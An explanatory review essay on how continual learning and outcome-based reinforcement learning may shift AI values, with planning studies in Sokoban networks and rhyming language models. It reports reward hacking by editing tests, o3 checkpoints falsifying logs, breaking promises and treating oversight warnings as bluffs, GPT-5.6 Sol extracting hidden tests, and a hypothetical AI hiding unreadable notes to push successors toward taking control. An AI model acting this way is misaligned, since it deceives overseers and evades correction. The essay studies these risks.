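The calculation also shows a gap in the dilution argument. At temperature 1, the model writes all of the new training data, yet the influence of pretraining remains intact. Adding new data doesn't by itself weaken the old values, because a model with those values wrote the data. If the rule for keeping ideas doesn't depend on kindness, kindness can carry over from one round to the next.

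But a slight bias in the rule would change this. Suppose a model does honest work 99% of the time and cuts corners the other 1%, and corner-cutting work is 10% more likely to pass the check. The odds of corner-cutting then grow by a factor of 1.1 each round, and after 49 rounds it is the more common behaviour. If honest work were 10% more likely to pass, the odds of corner-cutting would shrink by the same factor each round. In a box that stays shut for thousands of years, a bias too small for anyone to measure could eventually determine which behaviour becomes more common. A company that replaces its model every few months, and tests each new one, runs each model for fewer rounds and has more chances to fix the check.

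### Imitating a learner

Byrnes argues separately that imitative learning can't teach the process of learning itself. His example uses a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. An imitator watches the network play Breakout through a million rounds of improvement, from random moves to skilled play. The developer then freezes the imitator's weights. The imitator may play as well as its teacher did, but Byrnes predicts that it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the teacher would.

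The teacher improved by changing its weights millions of times. A frozen imitator would have to reproduce all those changes in the temporary activity of its network, in effect running a second learning algorithm inside itself. Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would consider every possible program, including the teacher's, but he thinks no practical network could. In his view, a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate the way Joe changed during that month well enough to learn a field that nobody has invented yet.

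His critics replied that a language model isn't limited to its temporary activations, since it can write notes and read them back. Byrnes answered that notes are just more text the model has to understand. To produce each new token, the model passes everything in its context window through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on earlier layers. If understanding eigenvectors takes more steps than the network has layers, he thinks no explanation will help, including one the model wrote itself. He compares this to hiring many people in succession who have never seen linear algebra, giving each an hour and their predecessors' notes, and expecting them to invent the subject.

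The comparison may underrate how much the notes can help. A model could break an idea into parts that its early layers can absorb quickly, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations for itself. Researchers have claimed in several papers to have taught a network by imitation to keep learning, but Byrnes knew of none in which the network clearly beat the best play its teacher had shown it. One reader reported a small exception. He trained a network to imitate 50 steps of a simple learning rule for choosing between slot machines, and it kept learning until step 100. But 100 steps is far less learning than a century of science, and that network had a memory that updates at every step, which standard language models lack.

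The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes a milder view than Byrnes. It suggests that learning in the context window probably recombines concepts the model already has, while weight updates could form new ones.

But most jobs don't require inventing a new field. The blogger HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent would write a few short memories that stay in its context window and detailed documentation that it can look up. In his example, an agent has a million-token context window and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

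HunterJay also proposes rewarding a model for the notes it writes. A fresh copy would receive the notes and attempt further tasks, and its score would count towards the reward for writing them, with a penalty for length. He warns that this could make the notes very dense and hard to read. Reward would then shape what the agent stores in memory, even though its weights stay fixed after release. Anyone relying on readable notes would have to check that people can still understand them.

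### Three routes to changed values

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways an agent's values could change if the agent learns on the job.

One route is training on data that nobody selected with values in mind. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, or tasks that cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. But an agent that learns at work trains on whatever the work rewards. The post compares such an agent to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. It also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework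 without obvious signs of AI, and the agent got better at helping the student cheat.

An agent's values can also change through reflection. The agent may come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. For example, a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian and care mainly about maximising welfare. That could lead the person to care about animals, but an extreme version of utilitarianism could justify killing everyone to end all suffering.

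An agent might reflect on its values even if no one intends it to. If it is supposed to be honest and harmless, it will meet cases where it can't be both, and it may settle them by ranking one value above the other. Its instructions may not cover a new situation, so it has to work out what people would want. It may also change its mind about something its values depend on. For example, an agent that cared about conscious beings and then decided that consciousness doesn't exist would have to find something else to care about, or care about nothing. Developers sometimes encourage reflection too. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them as its own.

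An agent with a lasting memory can carry its conclusions into later sessions. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that a saved belief can change how an agent applies a value without changing the value's wording. If an agent that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that some AI systems are people, it will apply all three values very differently from then on.

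Herd sees no easy way to block such beliefs, because an agent has reason to save mainly the conclusions that would affect what it does. He also expects long reflection to make an agent's values more coherent and stable, which he calls value crystallization. This would make good values harder to corrupt but also bad values harder to correct.

The last route is spread from one copy of a model to another. At present, ideas mostly pass between copies through people. In documented cases, chatbots took on a mystical persona and encouraged users to post prompts that would bring out the same persona in other chats. If thousands of copies shared a memory, one copy could influence the others directly.

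Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that the values most likely to spread this way are those that make an agent want long-term influence. Unlike most values, these give an agent a particular reason to recruit its successors, because later copies that share its aims will work towards them. He imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note, in a memory format that people can't read, to make later copies care more. Later copies could eventually care enough to try to take control of the company.

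Whether such a value spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to, on average, before someone deletes it. If the average is 1.2, one note becomes about 38 after 20 generations. If it is 0.8, the notes would almost certainly die out. Deleting notes more often lowers the average, and giving different groups of copies separate memories limits how far a note can travel. Mallen called the risk speculative in May 2025 because nobody had yet seen a clear example.

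These routes can also build on one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general aim by reflecting on it, and pass that aim on through shared memory.

### The worst of both, or the best of both

A hybrid agent gets its abilities and values from human text, reward and experience, which leads to two opposite predictions. In the worst case, the agent learns ruthless aims from reward, and broad knowledge and a pleasant manner from pretraining. The hopeful prediction is that the agent keeps the values it learned from human text, its memories stay readable, and developers continue its character training after release.

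An agent that combines the two methods could be more dangerous than one that uses either alone. A brain-like AGI would start out ignorant, and its programmers could watch it learn, whereas a hybrid agent starts out knowing a great deal about software, persuasion and how people test AI systems. Customers prefer a polite agent, so training on their approval would keep the hybrid polite even if its motives changed. Its politeness would then be poor evidence of its motives, unlike that of a model that relies mainly on imitation.

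Defenders of the hopeful view can answer that a few bad habits don't make an agent ruthless. Values that the training signal ignores can last, as in the temperature-1 case, and developers can keep reinforcing the ones they care about. In a protocol by Jackson and colleagues (2026), cited in the 2026 post, a model gets a small amount of character training every day before it goes back to work. Continual learning could also let developers promptly retrain an agent that handles a new situation badly, instead of adding another line to its instructions. However, the post includes the caveat that a method which teaches skills well may not teach values well.

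Design choices affect which of these outcomes is more likely.

| Design choice | Favours the best of both | Favours the worst of both |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the updates | Plain text that people can read | Weights or arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret |
| Limit on change | The agent stays close to the version that evaluators tested | The agent can drift arbitrarily far |
| Signal that selects what to keep | Checks for honesty as well as success | Task scores or customer approval alone |
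| Character training | Continues alongside other learning | Stops at release |
| Memory shared between copies | Separate memories, with regular resets | One permanent memory for every copy |

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, all of the risks are much worse when updates are both opaque and unbounded. When updates are readable, a person or another AI system can find a worrying conclusion in a text file and delete it. Bounded updates keep the agent close enough to the tested version for the test results to stay informative.

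The two properties don't always occur together. A small set of extra weights can be bounded but unreadable, while a text memory can grow until nobody has time to read it. Text also creates another risk, because an agent that has everything it has learned in ordinary files can copy them to another computer and start a new agent with the same personality, without having to steal the developer's weights.

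Redwood Research warns that agents could hide messages in innocent-looking notes, and that a developer who insists on readable memory may fall behind competitors who don't. According to the 2026 post, companies are somewhat unlikely to sell agents with opaque, unbounded updates to the general public, partly because readable notes may be enough for most office jobs. The post predicts more pressure to use such updates for the hardest research, where Byrnes's doubts about notes apply most strongly. Companies might keep the resulting agents for their own use and release tested snapshots to everyone else, so the public could be using the safer design while companies relied on the riskier one internally.

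### Predictions that evidence could test

Several of these claims can be turned into predictions that an experiment or a record of use could confirm or refute.

1. A model that repeatedly retrains on its own output, with no outside check or newly curated data, will stop improving or get worse. Steady gains over many rounds on new kinds of problem would count against Byrnes.

2. An imitator that has seen only the early part of a learner's progress will not go on to beat the best performance it saw. Byrnes would be wrong if its weights stayed frozen and it kept improving as the original learner did.

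3. If the worst-of-both view is right, an agent that keeps training on task results will increasingly favour its score over honesty or its users' interests, while remaining just as polite. The best-of-both view predicts that any such shift will stay small or level off.

4. Regular character training will preserve an agent's choices even when the agent has good reason to think that nobody can detect a violation. Good behaviour that appears only under apparent observation would support the worst-of-both view.

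5. When an agent's values change through readable notes, deleting the notes will restore its earlier choices. If the old choices don't return, readable memory offers less protection than its supporters expect.

6. In a memory shared by many copies, notes that express a wish for lasting influence will spread more than equally useful notes that don't. If both kinds spread at the same rate, Mallen's argument loses its main support.

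## Training experiments: does outcome-based reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

If outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue its score, the tendency should grow with training and show most clearly where the score and the user's wishes conflict. Researchers tested both predictions in 2026, mainly on copies of one OpenAI model saved at different points in its training. The later copies reasoned more about graders (the programs or models that score their output) and more often did what the grader would reward over what the user wanted. It is harder to tell how far this applies to released products, because a single act of cheating can have several causes.

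### Four readings of a cheat

Suppose a customer asks Tally, the invented coding agent, to fix a bug, and Tally edits the failing test so that it passes. Training may have reinforced a habit of editing tests, which Tally repeats regardless of the result. Tally may have misread the request and thought it was free to change the tests. It may have understood the request but treated a passing test as the task, to be achieved by any means. Or it may be seeking a good score and have edited the test because it expects a grader to run it.

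These explanations predict different responses to new information.

| Explanation | The customer forbids editing tests | Tally learns that the grader ignores tests and rewards tidy code |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It keeps editing them | It keeps editing them |
| Misread instruction | It stops | It keeps editing them, since the request is still unclear |
| Task by any means | It may continue, since the edit still makes the test pass | It keeps editing them |
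| Pursuit of the score | It continues if it expects the grader to reward the edit | It stops editing tests and tidies the code |

Only a score-seeker changes its behaviour when it learns what the grader rewards, so an informative experiment changes a model's beliefs about the grader and keeps the task the same. Real models may not fit the table neatly. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) similarly distinguishes reflexes instilled by training from flexible pursuit of reward. His example of a reflex is chatbots' verbal tics, which persist after a user objects to them. A commenter replied that more varied training would make the reflexes more sensitive to context, until they were hard to distinguish from pursuit of reward.

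Byrnes also objects to calling a deployed model's cheating "reward hacking". Many people used the term when users complained that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 lied and cheated, but reward hacking happens in training, and a deployed model normally receives no reward. o3 may have cheated to get correct answers during training, or its training may have prevented cheating but made it ruthless about results, which later led it to cheat. Better checkers would help with the first problem but not the second. In at least one case, the developer has identified the cause. Anthropic attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code that worked only for the test cases to reward hacking in training.

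### Reasoning about graders in the o3 run

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities. This part came before any safety training, so copies of the model saved during it show the effect of reinforcement learning before later training could remove or hide it.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracks the model's written reasoning through this run. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the run's training environments were alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, so the model had not started to suspect an alignment test everywhere.

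They also tracked a broader category, metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, even where total reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment for a grading program more often.

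Some of the reasoning depended on the consequences of the score. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on. This reasoning did not increase significantly in a variant where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If it were only a fixed verbal habit, the increase would have appeared in both tests.

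None of this shows misconduct. A careful programmer also thinks about hidden tests, and nostalgebraist complains that a model can't know which facts about its situation the researchers regard as off limits. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is harmless in itself, but they study it because a model would need it to get around oversight. In one test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers. It reasoned more and more about what the environment might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

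*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* uses a prompt that asks for an odd or an even number, while a hint in a data field shows that the grader rewards the opposite. The late copy followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released o3. It did so under different names for the reward field, and it even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. Neither telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned nor warning it that people would review its reasoning reduced the rate to zero. The model sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff.

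This looks like pursuit of the score, but it is hard to rule out that the model misread the task, since it considers so many interpretations. In the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one contributor says the model often argues itself into believing that the developers really wanted the misaligned action. Commenters on the toy environment also disagreed about why the model sought the score. One thought that only a model that cares about its score on the current task would cheat so openly, since a model with longer-term plans would hide it. Someone replied that training had not yet penalized open cheating, so either kind of model might go for the reward.

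Safety training changed this behaviour unevenly. Between the last capabilities checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large improvement in the log test is ambiguous, because the model may have learned better reasons for behaving well or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

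### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, rather than relying on what the model writes about its reasons.

They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do coding tasks with prompts that mention neither preference. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

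gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate that starts near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

Each part of the design removes an alternative explanation. A model told about the grader in its prompt might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. In an early version of the experiment, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. Giving the grader and users conflicting preferences prevents that inference. The researchers also chose style preferences that don't affect whether the code works, such as single or double quotation marks. An agent pursuing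 the task by any means has no reason to follow the grader on those, and an old habit can't adjust to a preference that the researchers have just made up.

To validate the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four test sets, partly because the original model already did. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model than for measuring how much either one seeks reward.

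The researchers then applied it to four copies of o3 from the capabilities run, using 36 separately trained models for each copy and 14 sets of coding tests. On average, the preference for the grader grew during training, whether the opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The balance among those three opponents changed comparatively little. If a late copy were only better at absorbing documents, it should have become more responsive to all three opponents as well. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on agentic programming exercises, which are closer to everyday work.

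A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished.

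| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task changed little. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. The same pattern appeared in the test about falsifying logs. These results are the strongest evidence that outcome-based training can produce reward-seeking, because the late copy kept or broke its word depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

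However, this evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the copies had received no safety training. Models also didn't always recall the documents when they mattered. In one published example, the late copy remembered the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's opposite preference, so it may not have noticed any conflict. The copies' written reasoning also shows less of a trend than their behaviour. On tests for reward-seeking, two copies from the run reasoned openly about graders at almost the same rate, 30% and 32% of the time.

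Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from the internal activity of other companies' models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled attempts where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore affects behaviour, although a model could also use it without seeking reward, to predict which errors a fair test would catch.

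### When training rewards cheating

Very little successful cheating was observed in the o3 run. By contrast, Redwood Research trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where cheating could easily succeed. A solution counted as correct if it passed its unit tests, but the models could rewrite the tests, and both learned to do so.

Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals, using documents that never mentioned rewriting tests. The average gap in favour of whichever the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A narrow habit of rewriting tests would not make a model follow the grader's coding preferences, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned to please graders in general. The smaller change in Kimi is hard to interpret, because the documents were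 about OpenAI and Kimi comes from a different company, but it is consistent with the impression at Redwood Research that Kimi had become reward-seeking less readily.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how rewarding a model for cheating affects its wider behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, training a model on overt reward hacking made it misbehave on prompts unlike those it had trained on, which is a form of emergent misalignment. A possible reason is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

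That explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the hack is allowed. The model may still hack and receive the reward, but it is no longer defying its instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce defiance. Højmark and colleagues call this remedy partial. A 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues found that common interventions against emergent misalignment can leave it in place but hidden until some feature of the context triggers it.

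If permission to hack reduces the wider harm, then the harm depends partly on the mismatch between what the developers asked for and what they rewarded, and not only on the reward or the hacking itself. The o3 run fits this account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues on the o3 copies and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. Reinforcement learning had made o3 attentive to graders without giving it a generally malicious character.

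### What GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows

A model that has finished its safety training can still cheat heavily in tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

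METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

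| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheat as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, because every attempt at them involved cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

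Simple habit is unlikely to explain all the cheating, because extracting secret tests takes several steps fitted to the task. The examples don't show whether the models were trying to complete the task or raise their score, since passing the secret tests would do both. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from misread instructions.

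Nostalgebraist used the same model almost daily and reports that he never saw it cheat, either in software design discussions or in coding. He argues that an agent that pursued a score in every situation would be nearly useless to him, because it would keep searching for answer keys that don't exist. He thinks models pursue reward flexibly in settings that resemble graded exercises, and bring only leftover habits into ordinary work. Bronson Schoen, who worked on both o3 studies, replied that other users do see reward hacking in routine coding, and that the experiments show models adapting to what they think a grader wants. Nostalgebraist accepted the experimental finding and said his claim was about which contexts bring out the behaviour.

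Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given type of situation. But a feature of the situation other than grading may be what matters. One commenter pointed out that training episodes tend to be long and unsupervised, whereas nostalgebraist checks in with the model often. Another suspected that models cheat as a last resort when they reach the limit of their ability. METR's long tasks are graded, unsupervised and at the limit of the model's ability, so its result can't show which of these conditions leads a model to cheat.

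### What a pass-or-fail reward can add

Byrnes gives a reason to expect outcome-based training to change a model less than pretraining does. In a comment on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, he argues that a pass-or-fail check provides few bits of information, and none if the model never succeeds. Pretraining therefore has to make the model capable enough that some attempts succeed.

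The amount of information can be calculated. If a model passes a check with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half, about 0.011 bits when p is one in a thousand, and nothing when p is zero. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens and still yield no more than a single bit, while pretraining gives the model something to correct at every token.

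Reinforcement learning can still enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100 million attempts, so training on that problem alone would be ineffective. Training on easier problems might raise its success on each step to 90%, and it would then solve the full problem about 43% of the time. The model could already do each step occasionally, so one could say that training only raised the odds of existing abilities, but for a user the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

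The number of weights that training changes is an equally poor guide to its effect on choices. When Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs in the open-weight models, they used a method called LoRA, which leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are two thin matrices of rank 32. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, they together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. Changes of this kind were used first to create the grader-pleasing model and then to implant the opposing beliefs, and they were enough to produce the model's 81-point gap. The model was trained to imitate chosen texts, not with reinforcement learning, but the result shows that a small change to a network can decide what it does when authorities disagree.

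In the promise-breaking experiment, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy of o3 and by about 68 in the late copy. That roughly 34-fold increase is about 5 bits, close to the gain from outcome-based training in Byrnes's example of the proof. Over that range, a model goes from taking some notice of the grader to usually doing what it thinks the grader wants.

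### More training or faulty environments

Faulty environments can't easily explain all of the o3 run's results. Observed successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments, yet the model reasoned more about graders and sided with them more often. A sound grader can have this effect too, because a model scores better when it correctly anticipates what the grader will check, even if it never cheats. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) also found, in three test environments, that reinforcement learning can make behaviour more dependent on oversight without rewarding scheming. Undetected cheating could still have contributed to the o3 results, because the researchers could count only the hacks they found.

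Faults in the training environments still matter a great deal. The training that let gpt-oss-120b rewrite its tests more than doubled its sensitivity to the grader. Emergent misalignment has appeared where training rewarded overt cheating, but not in the o3 run. Most likely, outcome-based training by itself makes a model attend to whatever grades it, and faulty environments turn much of that attention into cheating and sometimes into broader misconduct. The evidence for the effect of outcome-based training by itself comes mainly from one model family.

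The type of grader probably also matters. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, Byrnes links automatic checkers to "literal genie" behaviour, in which a model satisfies the check by any means, including breaking into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. When another language model is the judge, he expects a "trickster" that presents poor work as a success. His rule of thumb is that more of one kind of training brings more of the corresponding fault. He adds that a model trained with both may work out which grader it faces and behave accordingly. He bases this on other people's reports and says he is not a heavy user of language models himself.

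A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, some with sound checkers and others with exploitable ones, and measure the gap between grader and user at regular intervals. If the gap grew only with the exploitable checkers, fixing the environments would be enough. If it also grew with the sound ones, a developer could remove every known exploit and still get a model whose honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

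## Looking inside models for planning

In the promise-breaking experiment, the late copy of o3 acted as if it had worked out what its grader would reward and chosen accordingly. Its behaviour alone can't show that it did, because training might have tied certain beliefs directly to certain actions with no prediction in between. Researchers can look for the prediction in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it runs. They have found that some language models choose a word several words in advance and write towards it. The evidence for planning towards a result outside the text comes mainly from a small puzzle-solving network that isn't a language model.

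### What would count as planning inside a network

Three findings would together show that a predicted future guides a network's actions: the network represents a future state, the representation exists before the action that leads to that state, and changing the representation changes the action in the expected way.

Researchers usually look for a representation with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some fact from the activations. A successful probe doesn't prove that a model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses it, researchers overwrite part of the activations while the network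 runs and see how its behavior changes.

Hanna and Ameisen also require evidence that helps separate planning from recall. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also affects which words the model writes before that one. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would probably write "is" either way, so it has only recalled a fact early.

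Planning in Byrnes's sense requires more than choosing a rhyme in advance. A model can produce a rhyme by writing it, but an outcome in the world depends on how software or people respond. Byrnes's planner also compares candidate actions by their predicted results, whereas a model could aim for a single target without considering any other.

Researchers could also test Tally's choice between two repairs by changing its internal representations, rather than by telling it that the year-end report no longer uses the rounding function. They would look for a representation of the report breaking that is active before the edit. They would then replace it with a representation of the report still working and see whether Tally switched to the simpler repair.

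### A network that learned to plan from reward

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. The network had no text to imitate and no built-in planner or model of the game.

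They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board, so the network had computed much of this information. The predicted directions, drawn as arrows across the board, traced routes from boxes to targets.

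The network built these routes step by step. In the published examples, it extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and it replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the network ran 15 extra rounds of internal computation, and the routes then predicted its later moves more accurately.

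The interventions used a simple sum:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the network's activations for one square, and w is the direction in activation space that the probe had learned for a label such as "the player never steps here". The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with the same choice for a box. They marked the short route as unused and added one arrow pointing along the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer the researchers changed. The box took the long route in 56% to 81%. Using random directions of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time on average.

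The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaced a poor route with a better one. The task also made plans easier to look for, because it is fairly clear what a plan must contain on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The result from Bush and colleagues still matters for hybrid agents because it shows that training on reward can produce a planner that nobody designed.

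### Writing towards a rhyme

The best-known evidence from a language model concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They approximated its computation with 30 million features, artificial units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another.

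"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

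Changing these features at the line break changed the last word, but changing them anywhere else had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line to suit "habit", so the planned word was influencing the words before it. The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line that ended in "gentle light", for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". A memorised couplet can't explain this, because the model wrote a sensible line leading to a word that the researchers had chosen and that didn't rhyme.

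This meets all three requirements for a textual target. It is less clear how often the model plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other poems or their features had failed to capture the plan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

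### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in open-weight Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. Switching off features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five made models that had failed the task much better at it.

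Hanna and Ameisen report that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on the result of a subtraction. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The possible objection that "an accountant" is a single memorised phrase doesn't apply well to this case, though the plan reaches only one word ahead.

On couplets, the same models did little planning. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning without backward planning. Their account of the mechanism suggests an even more modest description, in which the model retrieves the rhyme sound from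 the first line near the end of the second.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open-weight models from three families. In each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better in larger models. They then ran each model on pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied activations from the second run into the first (activation patching). If the model then rhymed with "fear", the copied activations carried the rhyme it used.

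| Model | Switched rhyme when patched at the first line's last word | Switched rhyme when patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

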